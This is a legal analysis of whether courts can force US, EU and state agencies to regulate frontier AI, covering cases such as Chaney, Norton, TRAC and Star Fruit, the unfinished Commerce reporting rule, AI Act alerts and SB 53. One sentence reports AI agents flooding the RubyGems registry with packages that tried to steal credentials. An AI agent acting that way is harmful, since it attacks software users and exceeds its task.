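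In *Chaney*, Rehnquist rejected the idea that courts should step in because the interests at stake are important enough, and left that decision to Congress. This is a particular problem for plaintiffs who rely on the scale of a danger. Courts have applied the presumption against review even to nuclear safety. According to a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court, an appeals court dismissed a challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action. The judges found no standard for reviewing the refusal in the Atomic Energy Act or the Commission's regulations, and did not accept that the Commission had abdicated its responsibilities.

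The closest technology case concerned privacy. Google had settled FTC charges over its Buzz social network by accepting a consent order, a binding agreement about its future conduct. In January 2012 it announced privacy policy changes that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thought would breach the order. EPIC sued the FTC, claiming that the agency had a "mandatory, nondiscretionary duty" to enforce the order, and wanted it to sue Google within five days. The FTC (2012) replied that precedent, *Chaney* above all, "universally rejects such efforts".

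Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the case that February. Benton's *Judge dismisses lawsuit over Google privacy changes* (2012) reports that she found no sign that "Congress intended courts to monitor the FTC's enforcement of its own consent decrees". She did not decide whether Google was breaking the order, as EPIC's *Judge Rules that Courts Lacks Jurisdiction over FTC* (2012) stressed, and she noted that the FTC might still bring a case. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in March. That August, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million for a different violation of the same order, misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC was willing to enforce the order, but it chose which violation to pursue and when. If an AI developer signed a consent order about safety testing and then ignored it, an outside group would face the same obstacle as EPIC in asking a court to make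 the FTC enforce it.

The presumption has limits, and a plaintiff would need to fit the case within one of them:

- Congress has told the agency when to enforce. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), the Secretary of Labor had to investigate complaints about union elections and "shall" sue on finding probable cause, so the Court allowed review of a refusal.
- The agency refuses only because it believes it has no jurisdiction.
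- The agency has consciously adopted a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its legal responsibilities. The usual example is *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which federal officials had stopped enforcing civil rights law against segregated schools and colleges.
- The refusal violates someone's constitutional rights.
- The agency will not enforce a regulation that is still in force. Justice William Brennan added this one in a concurring opinion.

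The majority in *Chaney* relied on *Dunlop*. It expressed no view on whether courts could review a refusal based on jurisdiction or a policy of abdication, and it set constitutional claims aside. Plaintiffs can argue for review on these grounds but cannot treat them as settled exceptions.

### Challenging silence and delay

If the agency has not answered, the plaintiff can invoke section 706(1), which requires courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". But the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted this provision narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004).

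The case concerned off-road vehicles damaging federal land in Utah. The Bureau of Land Management had to manage certain areas "so as not to impair" their suitability for protection as wilderness, and environmental groups claimed that it had failed to do so by letting the vehicles in. All nine justices ruled against them. Scalia wrote that a claim can proceed only if an agency "failed to take a discrete agency action that it is required to take".

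A discrete action is a definite step such as issuing a rule, granting a licence or deciding a case, not an entire programme or a general failure to reach a goal. The law must also require the action. The Bureau had a binding goal, but Congress had let it choose the means, and no law required it to keep every vehicle out. Scalia feared that if judges could order agencies to comply with broad goals, they would have to decide whether the agencies had complied, and would end up managing the agencies' daily work.

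Even when both conditions hold, the judge can order the agency to act but cannot dictate the result. Scalia's example was a 1996 law that gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to write regulations on connecting telephone networks. A court could have ordered the FCC to issue the regulations promptly, but could not have decided their content.

The groups also relied on the Bureau's land use plan, which promised that officials would monitor vehicles in one damaged area. The Court declined to enforce the promise, treating it as a statement of priorities that depended on funding and on more urgent work. It added that agencies would write vaguer plans if judges held them to every sentence. Courts would almost certainly treat an agency's AI strategy that promises future safety rules the same way.

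Under this test, a court would immediately dismiss a claim that the Commerce Department has failed to keep frontier AI safe. It would usually allow a claim that the department has not answered a petition, because answering is a definite step that section 555 requires. The parties would then argue over whether the delay was unreasonable.

To decide whether an agency has delayed unreasonably, courts use six factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. The case was decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies. A consumer group had petitioned the FCC in 1979 over alleged overcharging by the telephone company AT&T. Cowen's *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. Federal Communications Commission* recounts that, five years later, the FCC had repeatedly announced plans to settle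 the matter but had not done so. The table applies the factors to an imaginary petition for mandatory testing of frontier models that an agency has left unanswered for two years.

| *TRAC* factor | The unanswered AI petition |
|---|---|
| A "rule of reason" governs the time an agency may take | Favours the agency: courts have tolerated much longer delays |
| A timetable from Congress can show what is reasonable | No help to the petitioner unless the statute contains one |
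| Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation | Favours the petitioner, and is probably the best argument available |
| The court considers the effect of faster action on the agency's other priorities | Favours the agency, especially if it has few AI specialists |
| The court considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly | Favours the petitioner if the feared harm is credible |
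| The court need not find that the agency acted improperly | Spares the petitioner from proving that officials stalled on purpose |

The D.C. Circuit did not apply its new test to the FCC, which had promised to move quickly. The court kept the case open until the FCC finished and made the agency report on its progress. Four years later, in *In Re Monroe Communications Corporation*, the court described mandamus, an order compelling officials to perform a duty, as an extraordinary remedy for egregious delay.

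A delay usually has to last years before a court finds it egregious. The D.C. Circuit sent a rule back to the FCC in 2002 so that the FCC could explain its legal basis, and it dismissed a first complaint about delay in 2005. In *In re Core Communications* (D.C. Circuit, 2008), six years after sending the rule back, the court gave the FCC until November to explain the rule or have it vacated. The FCC produced an explanation on the last day.

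An agency with a long queue can also defend a delay by pointing to the others who are waiting. The Mashpee, a Native American tribe in Massachusetts, sued because the Bureau of Indian Affairs had not considered their petition for federal recognition. Ten petitions were waiting, six of them for at least five years, and government auditors estimated that the backlog could take 15 years to clear. A trial judge ordered the Bureau to take up the Mashpee petition immediately. The D.C. Circuit overturned that order in 2003 because the judge had not given enough weight to the other tribes in line.

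These time scales are too slow for AI. At the end of 2020, the best-known language model was GPT-3, and a petition filed then about its risks would have been useless if it took six years to force an answer, as in *Core*. A petitioner could argue that the rule of reason should reflect the speed of the technology, and the factor on health and welfare supports that. But a judge would then be asking an agency to decide a difficult technical question faster than agencies normally decide easy ones.

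### Which statutes could carry an AI petition

Four federal statutes are plausible homes for an AI petition, and none contains a plain duty to write safety rules for frontier models.

The FTC Act has the widest reach. It prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Releasing a model with known dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards might qualify. But under the Act the FTC "may" make rules against unfair practices, which leaves the choice to the agency, and it must first have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent. Congress used "shall" for bringing individual complaints, but only where the FTC considers that a case would serve the public interest. Nothing in the Act requires the FTC to make rules once it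 finds a danger, as the Clean Air Act requires of the EPA.

The Consumer Product Safety Act also allows, but does not require, the regulator to set standards for products that pose an unreasonable risk of injury. The regulator must rely on voluntary industry standards instead if they would reduce the risk adequately and companies are likely to follow them. The Act covers "articles" for use in homes, schools or recreation, so a petitioner would have to show that a model running in a data centre is an article. The original 1972 Act required the regulator to answer petitions within 120 days and let dissatisfied petitioners go to a trial court, but Congress repealed that section in 1981.

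Export control law comes closest to a mandatory duty. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the President "shall" run a continuing process to identify emerging technologies essential to national security, and the Secretary of Commerce "shall" set appropriate controls on their export. These controls would not stop a dangerous release within the United States. More important for a plaintiff, the Act exempts these functions from most of the APA, including its chapter on judicial review.

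In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a framework that extended licensing for advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some closed models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with its main requirements, Commerce told its officials not to enforce it, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. Brennan wanted courts to be able to review this kind of refusal to enforce a published regulation, but because of that exemption, a group that wanted the controls enforced could not have used the APA to challenge it. In March 2026 Commerce also dropped a later draft rule on chip exports, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. Nobody could have sued to enforce that draft, because it never became a rule.

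The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 of the act lets the President demand information from companies. The Biden administration used that power for AI, and came closer to binding federal rules on frontier developers than any administration before or since.

### The Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule

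In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to make frontier developers report to the government. Commerce sent some companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and published a proposed rule on 11 September. Under the rule, anyone planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations in the next six months, or to acquire a very large computing cluster in that time, would have had to notify Commerce every quarter. The developer would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its security, its ownership of model weights and its safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself.

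Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the rule, called the information "vital" for ensuring that AI is safe and reliable. The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy. There is no sign that Commerce has since completed or formally withdrawn the proposal.

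Suppose a nonprofit that has standing sues in early 2027 to make Commerce finish the rule. Issuing a final rule is a discrete action, so the claim passes the first half of the *Norton* test. The second half is the problem, because the nonprofit must show that a law requires Commerce to issue the rule. The words "shall require" came from Biden's order, which is no longer in force and which contained the usual clause denying outsiders any right to enforce it. The Defense Production Act lets the President seek information that may be necessary or appropriate "in his discretion", but does not command him to do so.

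The plaintiff might argue instead that Commerce has delayed unreasonably, because more than two years have passed since the proposal. But the Supreme Court said in a footnote to *Norton* that a delay cannot be unreasonable if the agency never had to act. A proposal does not bind the agency that publishes it, just as the land use plan did not bind the Bureau in Utah. Commerce's statement that the information was vital does not create a duty either. The trial court would very probably dismiss the case without hearing any evidence about AI.

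A nonprofit would do better to petition Commerce to adopt the rule and then sue over the response. But section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under the Act from sections 551 to 559 of the APA, which contain both the right to petition and the duty to answer. The government would therefore argue that it could ignore the petition. Section 709 normally requires a 30-day comment period of its own, which Commerce provided in 2024.

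The nonprofit can reply that the exemption covers regulations "issued" under the Act, while its complaint is that Commerce has issued none. The exemption also does not cover sections 701 to 706, on judicial review. This reading is plausible, but a court could easily find it odd that Congress would exempt making a rule from the APA's procedures but not refusing to make one.

If the nonprofit won that argument and Commerce denied the petition, the outcome would depend on Commerce's reasons. If Commerce said it preferred the voluntary accord, a judge would probably either uphold the denial or decline to review it. A similar answer failed in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but the Defense Production Act has no trigger like the Clean Air Act's endangerment finding. If Commerce said the Defense Production Act does not allow such a rule, the nonprofit would have a real chance, because that is a question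 of law. Even if the nonprofit won, Commerce would only have to reconsider the petition, and could then deny it on policy grounds. The nonprofit would also have to check that section 705 was still in force, since it is a temporary power that lapses unless Congress renews it.

A short statute would remove nearly all of these obstacles. If Congress ordered the Commerce Department to issue reporting rules for frontier developers within six months, a suit filed in the seventh month would resemble Justice Scalia's example in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance, in which the Federal Communications Commission misses a six-month statutory deadline for telephone rules. Commerce could ask for more time but would have little else to argue.

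### When an agency acts and a developer sues

If a plaintiff persuades an agency to regulate, a court may still strike down the rule at a developer's request. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have made that more likely.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against a climate rule that would have shifted electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewable sources. The EPA had relied on its power to set standards based on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that an agency claiming power over a question of vast economic and political significance must show clear authorization from Congress, and that a vague phrase in a rarely used section was not enough. Lawyers call this requirement the major questions doctrine.

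In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but judges determine the limits of that discretion.

*Loper Bright* can also help a plaintiff who wants regulation. When an agency denies a petition because it believes it lacks authority, the court does not defer to the agency on that point. The major questions doctrine, by contrast, applies only against agencies that claim new powers.

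Together, *Norton* and these decisions put plaintiffs suing over AI risks in a difficult position. Old statutes with broad wording, such as the ban on unfair practices, can be read to cover frontier models, but they leave the agency free to do nothing, and opponents can object that Congress never had AI in mind. Narrow wording can create an enforceable duty, but Congress wrote the existing narrow duties for telephone networks and other familiar subjects.

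The Commerce proposal would probably have been easier to defend than most. A developer could have argued that section 705 allows studies of what industry can supply for defence, but not a permanent system of quarterly reports on safety tests. Commerce had prepared an answer by linking each kind of information to defence. It argued that the armed forces need to know whether models are reliable enough to build into equipment, and whether enemies could steal or misuse them. The rule also covered very few companies and only required them to report, which is hard to describe as a question of vast economic significance. An FTC rule that forbade the release of dangerous models would be much harder to defend, because it would give a consumer protection agency control over a major industry based on one general word, "unfair".

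### Suing for records

Any member of the public can already enforce one mandatory duty in this area, the duty to release records under the Freedom of Information Act. Federal agencies must release requested records unless an exemption applies, and they normally have 20 working days to decide. If an agency refuses or does not respond in time, the requester can sue. The judge then considers the matter afresh, without the deference in *Chaney*, and the agency must justify withholding each record.

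Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has used the Freedom of Information Act to seek records of the government's confidential framework for testing frontier models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group requested records in August of the framework, the participating companies and its legal basis. On 1 September 2026, the group sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, it also wants the rules on who gets access to frontier models and any related contracts, and it asked the court to order the release of unclassified material by 30 September. A White House spokesperson answered that being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them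 to everyone". The Act has no exemption on that ground, but the government can invoke its exemptions for classified information, companies' confidential business information and internal deliberations.

The records could help a later case about inaction. They might show which dangers officials learned about from the tests, which would make it harder for an agency to deny a petition by calling the risk speculative. They might also show whether Commerce considered mandatory reporting and why it decided against it. If they showed that the framework contained few real tests, a petitioner could attach them as evidence and make the agency explain why it relied on a voluntary scheme.

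Documents from Protect Democracy's suit could also help people who want less federal control of frontier models, not only those who want more. Allen claims that the executive branch is already choosing which companies can release their products, without any legal authority. If the documents supported that claim, the government would have acted, and a developer could ask a court to set the framework aside.

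## Duties to act under the EU AI Act and state AI laws

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a binding law on frontier models, the AI Act, which puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Because the Act already regulates these companies, a plaintiff in Europe would have to show that the regulator must use its powers, a choice the Act mostly leaves to the regulator.

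### The Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, regulates developers through its AI Office. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to a guide to the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, a model is presumed to be high-impact if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the Commerce Department's unfinished rule.

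The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Act calls the last two measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring one.

For a lawsuit over inaction, the verbs matter more than the size of the fines.

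| Provision | Verb | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 88(1) | shall | The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| Article 88(2) | may | National authorities ask the Commission to use its powers |
| Article 89(2) | shall | Companies that build on a model have the right to complain about its developer |
| Article 90(1) | may | The scientific panel sends the AI Office an alert |
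| Article 90(2) | may | The Commission uses its powers to assess the alert |
| Article 90(2) | shall | The AI Office informs the European AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, of any measure |
| Article 91 | may | The Commission requests documents and information |
| Article 92 | may | The Commission evaluates a model |
| Article 93 | may | The Commission requests compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
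| Article 101 | may | The Commission imposes fines |
| Implementing Regulation 2025/454, Article 19 | shall | The AI Office evaluates an alert, decides whether to launch measures, and processes the alert within two weeks |

The "shall" in Article 88(1) gives the Commission a power but does not oblige it to use that power. Because the power is exclusive, national regulators cannot enforce the rules it covers even if the Commission does nothing.

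The AI Office intends to use its discretion to start with technical talks with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls its "first tool of choice". The Office may use formal powers if the talks are not enough. It also promises "increased trust" to developers that follow an approved code of practice. A plaintiff who thinks this approach too gentle would struggle to persuade a court that a regulator in regular talks with developers has failed to act.

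### Alerts and complaints

The Act's early-warning system is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who may not work for a model developer during their two-year terms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows members to prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must agree to send it. Members can also ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer if a third of the panel supports the request.

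Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the scientific panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give reasons and describe the facts, but it does not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely, so OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach would be useful evidence.

Companies that build products on another developer's model have their own right to complain under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises that officials will examine the information and tell complainants if a complaint is ineligible. It sets no deadline and does not promise a decision on an eligible complaint.

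Under Article 85, anyone else can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products in each member state. The authority must take the complaint into account and may then ask the Commission to use its powers. The Future of Life Institute argues that Article 85 could cover breaches by model developers as well as those involving finished AI systems, but no court has confirmed this. Even on that reading, both the national authority and the Commission have discretion over whether to act on a citizen's complaint.

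The AI Office also needs to know when serious incidents occur. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI systems rather than models. The definition covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, so a developer could argue that a cybersecurity breach with no physical damage does not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding on companies or courts.

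OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry for software written in Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A court could hardly fault the Commission for failing to act on an incident that nobody had reported to it.

### Suing the Commission for a failure to act

Article 265 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) provides a specific lawsuit against EU institutions that fail to act. The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution does not define its position within two months, the applicant has two more months to sue.

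Member states and EU institutions can sue over any failure to act that infringes the Treaties. A private person can sue only if an institution failed to address an act to them, and that act cannot be a recommendation or an opinion. The courts have relaxed this rule slightly, so a private person can also sue over the failure to adopt an act addressed to someone else if it would concern them directly and individually. A nonprofit worried about a model released across Europe would very probably fail that test.

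Sweden won such a case over hormone-disrupting chemicals. A regulation on biocides, products that kill pests and germs, required the Commission to set scientific criteria for identifying these chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued in July 2014. The Commission argued that scientists had criticized its draft criteria and that it needed to study their economic impact. The General Court of the European Union rejected both arguments in *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015), because the regulation imposed a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to set the criteria by a fixed date.

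The word "shall" does not always create an obligation to act. In *Parliament v Commission* (2023), the European Court of Justice considered the Commission's refusal to suspend visa-free travel for Americans, which the Commission said would be counterproductive. The United States still required visas from citizens of Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania, and an EU regulation provided that after 24 months the Commission "shall adopt" a measure suspending the visa exemption for Americans.

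The European Parliament lost. The same regulation required the Commission to take account of relations with the other country, and the Court reasoned that this requirement would be pointless if suspension were automatic. The Commission therefore had discretion, and it had considered the required factors. The AI Act is less favourable to a plaintiff because its enforcement provisions do not even use the mandatory "shall".

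The Parliament did win a useful procedural point. The Commission argued that it had answered the call to act, so there was no failure left to review. The Court held that in a dispute between institutions, an explicit refusal does not end the failure. Private applicants usually cannot rely on this rule, because a reply that defines the institution's position ends an Article 265 case even if the applicant dislikes it.

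### Why Star Fruit blocks most private suits

Star Fruit, a Brussels company that imported bananas, believed that France's system for supplying its banana market broke European law. On 17 April 1987 it wrote to the European Commission, asking it to start infringement proceedings against France. According to the European Court of Justice's *Report for the Hearing delivered in Case 247/87* (1989), the Commission acknowledged the letter in May and said it would adopt the measures needed. Star Fruit sued on 14 August, three days before the four-month deadline.

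In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), the European Court of Justice dismissed Star Fruit's case as inadmissible for two reasons. The Commission had discretion over whether to bring proceedings, so a private company could not require it to take a particular position. The steps Star Fruit wanted would also have been addressed to France and did not concern the company directly and individually.

Later applicants tried other routes. In *Société nationale interprofessionnelle de la tomate and others v Commission* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that no one can ask it to annul a decision not to bring infringement proceedings. According to a summary on Lexploria, a legal database, Star Fruit and other companies later sued for damages and lost on this point because declining to sue a member state cannot breach the Treaty.

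A plaintiff could object that these cases concern diplomatically sensitive proceedings against governments, whereas the AI Act regulates companies. The objection has some force, because in competition law the Commission must examine each complaint about a company and give reasons for rejecting it, even though it can set priorities among complaints. The complainant can then challenge the rejection in court.

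Private companies have also won cases over the European Commission's failure to make a decision. In *ENU v Commission* (1993), a Portuguese uranium producer relied on a nuclear treaty that let it refer a dispute to the Commission and gave the Commission one month to decide. According to Lexploria's summary, the producer was entitled to judicial protection if no decision came. In the Court of First Instance's *Gestevision Telecinco SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1998), a Spanish television company won because the Commission had spent years on its complaints about state aid to public broadcasters without reaching a decision.

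A company using a frontier model is therefore the most plausible private plaintiff. It could argue that its right to complain under Article 89(2) would mean little without a right to an answer. However, the Act does not expressly require a decision on such complaints. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would get only a reasoned reply, which might well be a rejection.

### An alert that the Commission ignores

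Suppose the panel sends a complete alert on 1 February 2027, warning that a model can carry out cyberattacks on power grids, and the AI Office does nothing. According to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the Office "shall" evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch measures, and "shall" process it within two weeks, in this case by 15 February.

If Denmark, for example, calls on the Commission on 1 March to act, the Commission has until 1 May to respond. If it does not respond, Denmark has until about 1 July to sue. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could do the same.

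Denmark should complain that the AI Office has not decided what to do with the alert. As in Sweden's case, a regulation requires a specific step by a specific time. The Commission could point out that the two weeks run only from a complete alert, and that officials can ask the panel for more information before deciding. It might also argue that having to "process" an alert within two weeks does not necessarily mean having to decide on it by then, although the Future of Life Institute reads the rule as a deadline for the decision. These answers would sound weak after several months of silence.

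A claim that the Commission must restrict the model would almost certainly fail. Articles 90 and 93 use the word "may", and Article 19 expressly allows the AI Office to close an alert without taking measures.

The experts who wrote the alert probably could not sue, because the panel is an advisory body with no legal personality. A hospital or a nonprofit would face the obstacles in *Star Fruit*. A company that builds on the model could try to sue over its own unanswered complaint, but not over the panel's alert. None of them could go to a national court instead, because only the EU's courts can review an EU institution's failure to act, and a national judge cannot order interim measures before the Commission acts. Lexploria summarizes a ruling to that effect.

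If Denmark won, the court would declare that the Commission had broken the law, and the Commission would have to comply, which it could do by evaluating the alert and closing it. Denmark could then ask the court to annul that decision, but judges normally give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions and look for a manifest error.

Delay would favor the Commission. Sweden waited 17 months for its judgment, and the Parliament waited 30. Even after losing to Sweden, the Commission took until September 2017 to adopt the criteria on hormone-disrupting chemicals, almost four years after the original deadline. If the AI Office decided on the alert while Denmark's case was pending, the court would no longer need to rule. That might be the most useful result, because the lawsuit would have prompted a decision sooner than a judgment could.

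The Commission also set the two-week deadline itself, in an implementing regulation, and could amend it. In Sweden's case, the EU's legislature set the deadline, so the Commission had no power to extend it.

### What state officials must do

American state laws give officials less power than the AI Act gives the Commission, but they do contain some clear tasks. Under California's SB 53, state officials must do the following:

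- The Office of Emergency Services sets up a channel through which developers and the public can report critical safety incidents, and a confidential one for large developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally.
- The same office reviews the incident reports that developers send. It may also review the public's reports, but does not have to.
- From 1 January 2027, the office publishes an annual summary of incidents without naming the developers. The attorney general publishes a similar one on whistleblowers' reports.
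- By the same date, and every year after that, the Department of Technology recommends whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers.

The usual way to enforce such a task in California is a writ of mandate, a court order telling an official to perform a legal duty. Under section 1085 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the petitioner must show a clear and present duty and a sufficient interest in its performance, and there must be no adequate alternative remedy. If the Office of Emergency Services failed to publish its 2027 summary, a judge could order it to publish one but could not dictate the summary's conclusions.

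A writ can also force an official to make a decision that the law requires, without dictating the result. It does not apply to a decision about whether to prosecute. SB 53 provides that penalties of up to $1 million per violation "shall" be recovered in a civil action brought only by the attorney general. This wording limits who can sue without requiring the attorney general to sue. If a developer never published its safety framework and the attorney general ignored the breach, an outside group could not use the writ to start a case. Federal courts reach much the same result when agencies decline to enforce the law.

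California's courts have applied this distinction to a serious danger to health. In *AIDS Healthcare Foundation v. Los Angeles County Department of Public Health* (2011), a charity sought a writ ordering the county to make producers of pornographic films use condoms and vaccinate performers. State law said that health officers "shall take measures as may be necessary" to stop certain diseases from spreading. The court of appeal refused the writ because the statute left the choice of measures to the officers. The following year, the county's voters approved a condom requirement.

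New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A petitioner could use an Article 78 proceeding, New York's version of the writ of mandamus, to demand a missing annual report but not a prosecution. In *Alliance to End Chickens as Kaporos v. New York City Police Department* (2018), the state's highest court likewise declined to order the city to enforce its laws against the ritual slaughter of chickens in the street.

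Illinois's SB 315 also has to be read provision by provision. Illinois courts grant mandamus, their name for the writ, only if the petitioner has a clear right to relief and the official has both a clear duty to act and the authority to do so. A provision saying that a named agency "shall" publish a report by a certain date would meet that standard, but one that lets the attorney general seek penalties would not.

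Even a fully enforced reporting duty may produce little information. LawAI found that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in SB 53 count only once physical harm has occurred. A developer that loses control of a model must report it under that heading only if someone is killed or injured, so the Office of Emergency Services might never receive a report about a breach like the attack on Hugging Face. The office also cannot order a technical investigation or a follow-up report under SB 53.

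Governor Newsom has since issued Executive Order N-9-26, which asks a state agency to recommend amendments, including a wider definition of a reportable incident. LawAI wants the legislature to also authorize the Office of Emergency Services to compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish its findings. These powers would be valuable, but an outside group could not go to court to make the office use them unless the statute said that the office "shall" investigate certain incidents and publish its findings by a fixed date.

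## Constitutional and human-rights duties to protect life

Most statutes that could cover frontier AI allow officials to act but don't require them to, so a plaintiff may look for a duty to act in a constitution or a human-rights treaty. These texts can bind the legislature as well as the agencies it creates. Some constitutions only forbid the state from harming people. Others, like the main human-rights treaties, also impose positive obligations, which are duties to take steps to protect people, including from private companies.

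### The federal rule in the United States

In March 1984 a man in Wisconsin beat his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, into a coma. County social workers had known of suspected abuse for two years. They had once placed Joshua in a hospital's custody but soon returned him to his father. A caseworker then visited every month and recorded his injuries but did nothing more. Joshua survived with severe brain damage. He and his mother sued the county under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law.

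In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause does not oblige a state to protect people from each other. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the clause limits what a state may do and does not guarantee "certain minimal levels of safety and security". He considered such protection a matter for democratic politics. The matching clause in the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government, is also meant to protect people from the state.

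The ruling also makes it much less useful to prove that the government was warned. Joshua's lawyers argued that the county had to protect him because it knew of the danger and had promised to help. Rehnquist answered that such a duty arises when the state restrains a person's freedom, as in a prison or a psychiatric hospital, and not from the state's knowledge of the danger or its promises to help. Proof that federal officials had read developers' system cards and signed the Bletchley Declaration would therefore not establish a constitutional duty to act.

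Even mandatory wording in a statute may not give people a constitutional right to its enforcement. Colorado law provided that police "shall" enforce restraining orders, but officers did not act on a mother's repeated calls before her estranged husband killed their three daughters. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the statute gave her no entitlement to enforcement that the Due Process Clause would protect.

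Rehnquist noted that the county had "played no part" in creating the danger to Joshua, and several federal appeals courts have since allowed claims against officials who created or increased a danger. An AI plaintiff might argue that the federal government has done this by attacking state safety laws. But these courts usually look for an act that exposed a particular person or small group to harm, and for conduct that shocks the conscience, so the theory is a poor fit for a national technology policy. In *Juliana v. United States*, a trial judge accepted this kind of theory from young people suing over fossil fuels, but an appeals court later ordered the case dismissed for lack of standing.

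Justice Brennan's dissent in *DeShaney* would help a plaintiff suing over AI risk more. He noted that Wisconsin had directed doctors, neighbours and the police to send their reports of abuse to a single department, which then did nothing. He thought that a state that cuts off other sources of help and then refuses to provide any bears some responsibility for the result. A federal law that overrode state safety rules on frontier models without setting any of its own would come close to what he described. But only two other justices joined him, and the majority's rule remains the law.

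The Court left states free to impose wider duties on themselves, and Montana's constitution does so by guaranteeing a "clean and healthful environment". In December 2024, in *Held v. Montana*, a case brought by 16 young people, the Montana Supreme Court held six to one that this right includes a stable climate system. It struck down a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions in their environmental reviews.

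A plaintiff could use *Held* most directly against a state law that barred officials from examining the risks of AI. The case would be less useful against a state that had passed no law, because the Montana court only had to strike down a restriction that legislators had enacted. The plaintiff would also have to explain how a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI damages the environment.

### How the European duty developed

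By contrast, the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, requires the law to protect everyone's right to life under Article 2. The European Court of Human Rights has treated this as a positive obligation since the 1990s.

The usual test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a teenage pupil and, after months of worsening incidents, shot the boy and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police had missed the warning signs. The Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone's criminal acts, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. The family lost on this point because the Court did not think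 the police ought to have known that lives were in immediate danger.

Developers' warnings could help prove what officials ought to have known. But the Court designed the *Osman* test for threats to a particular person, and a warning that AI could kill very many people does not identify anyone.

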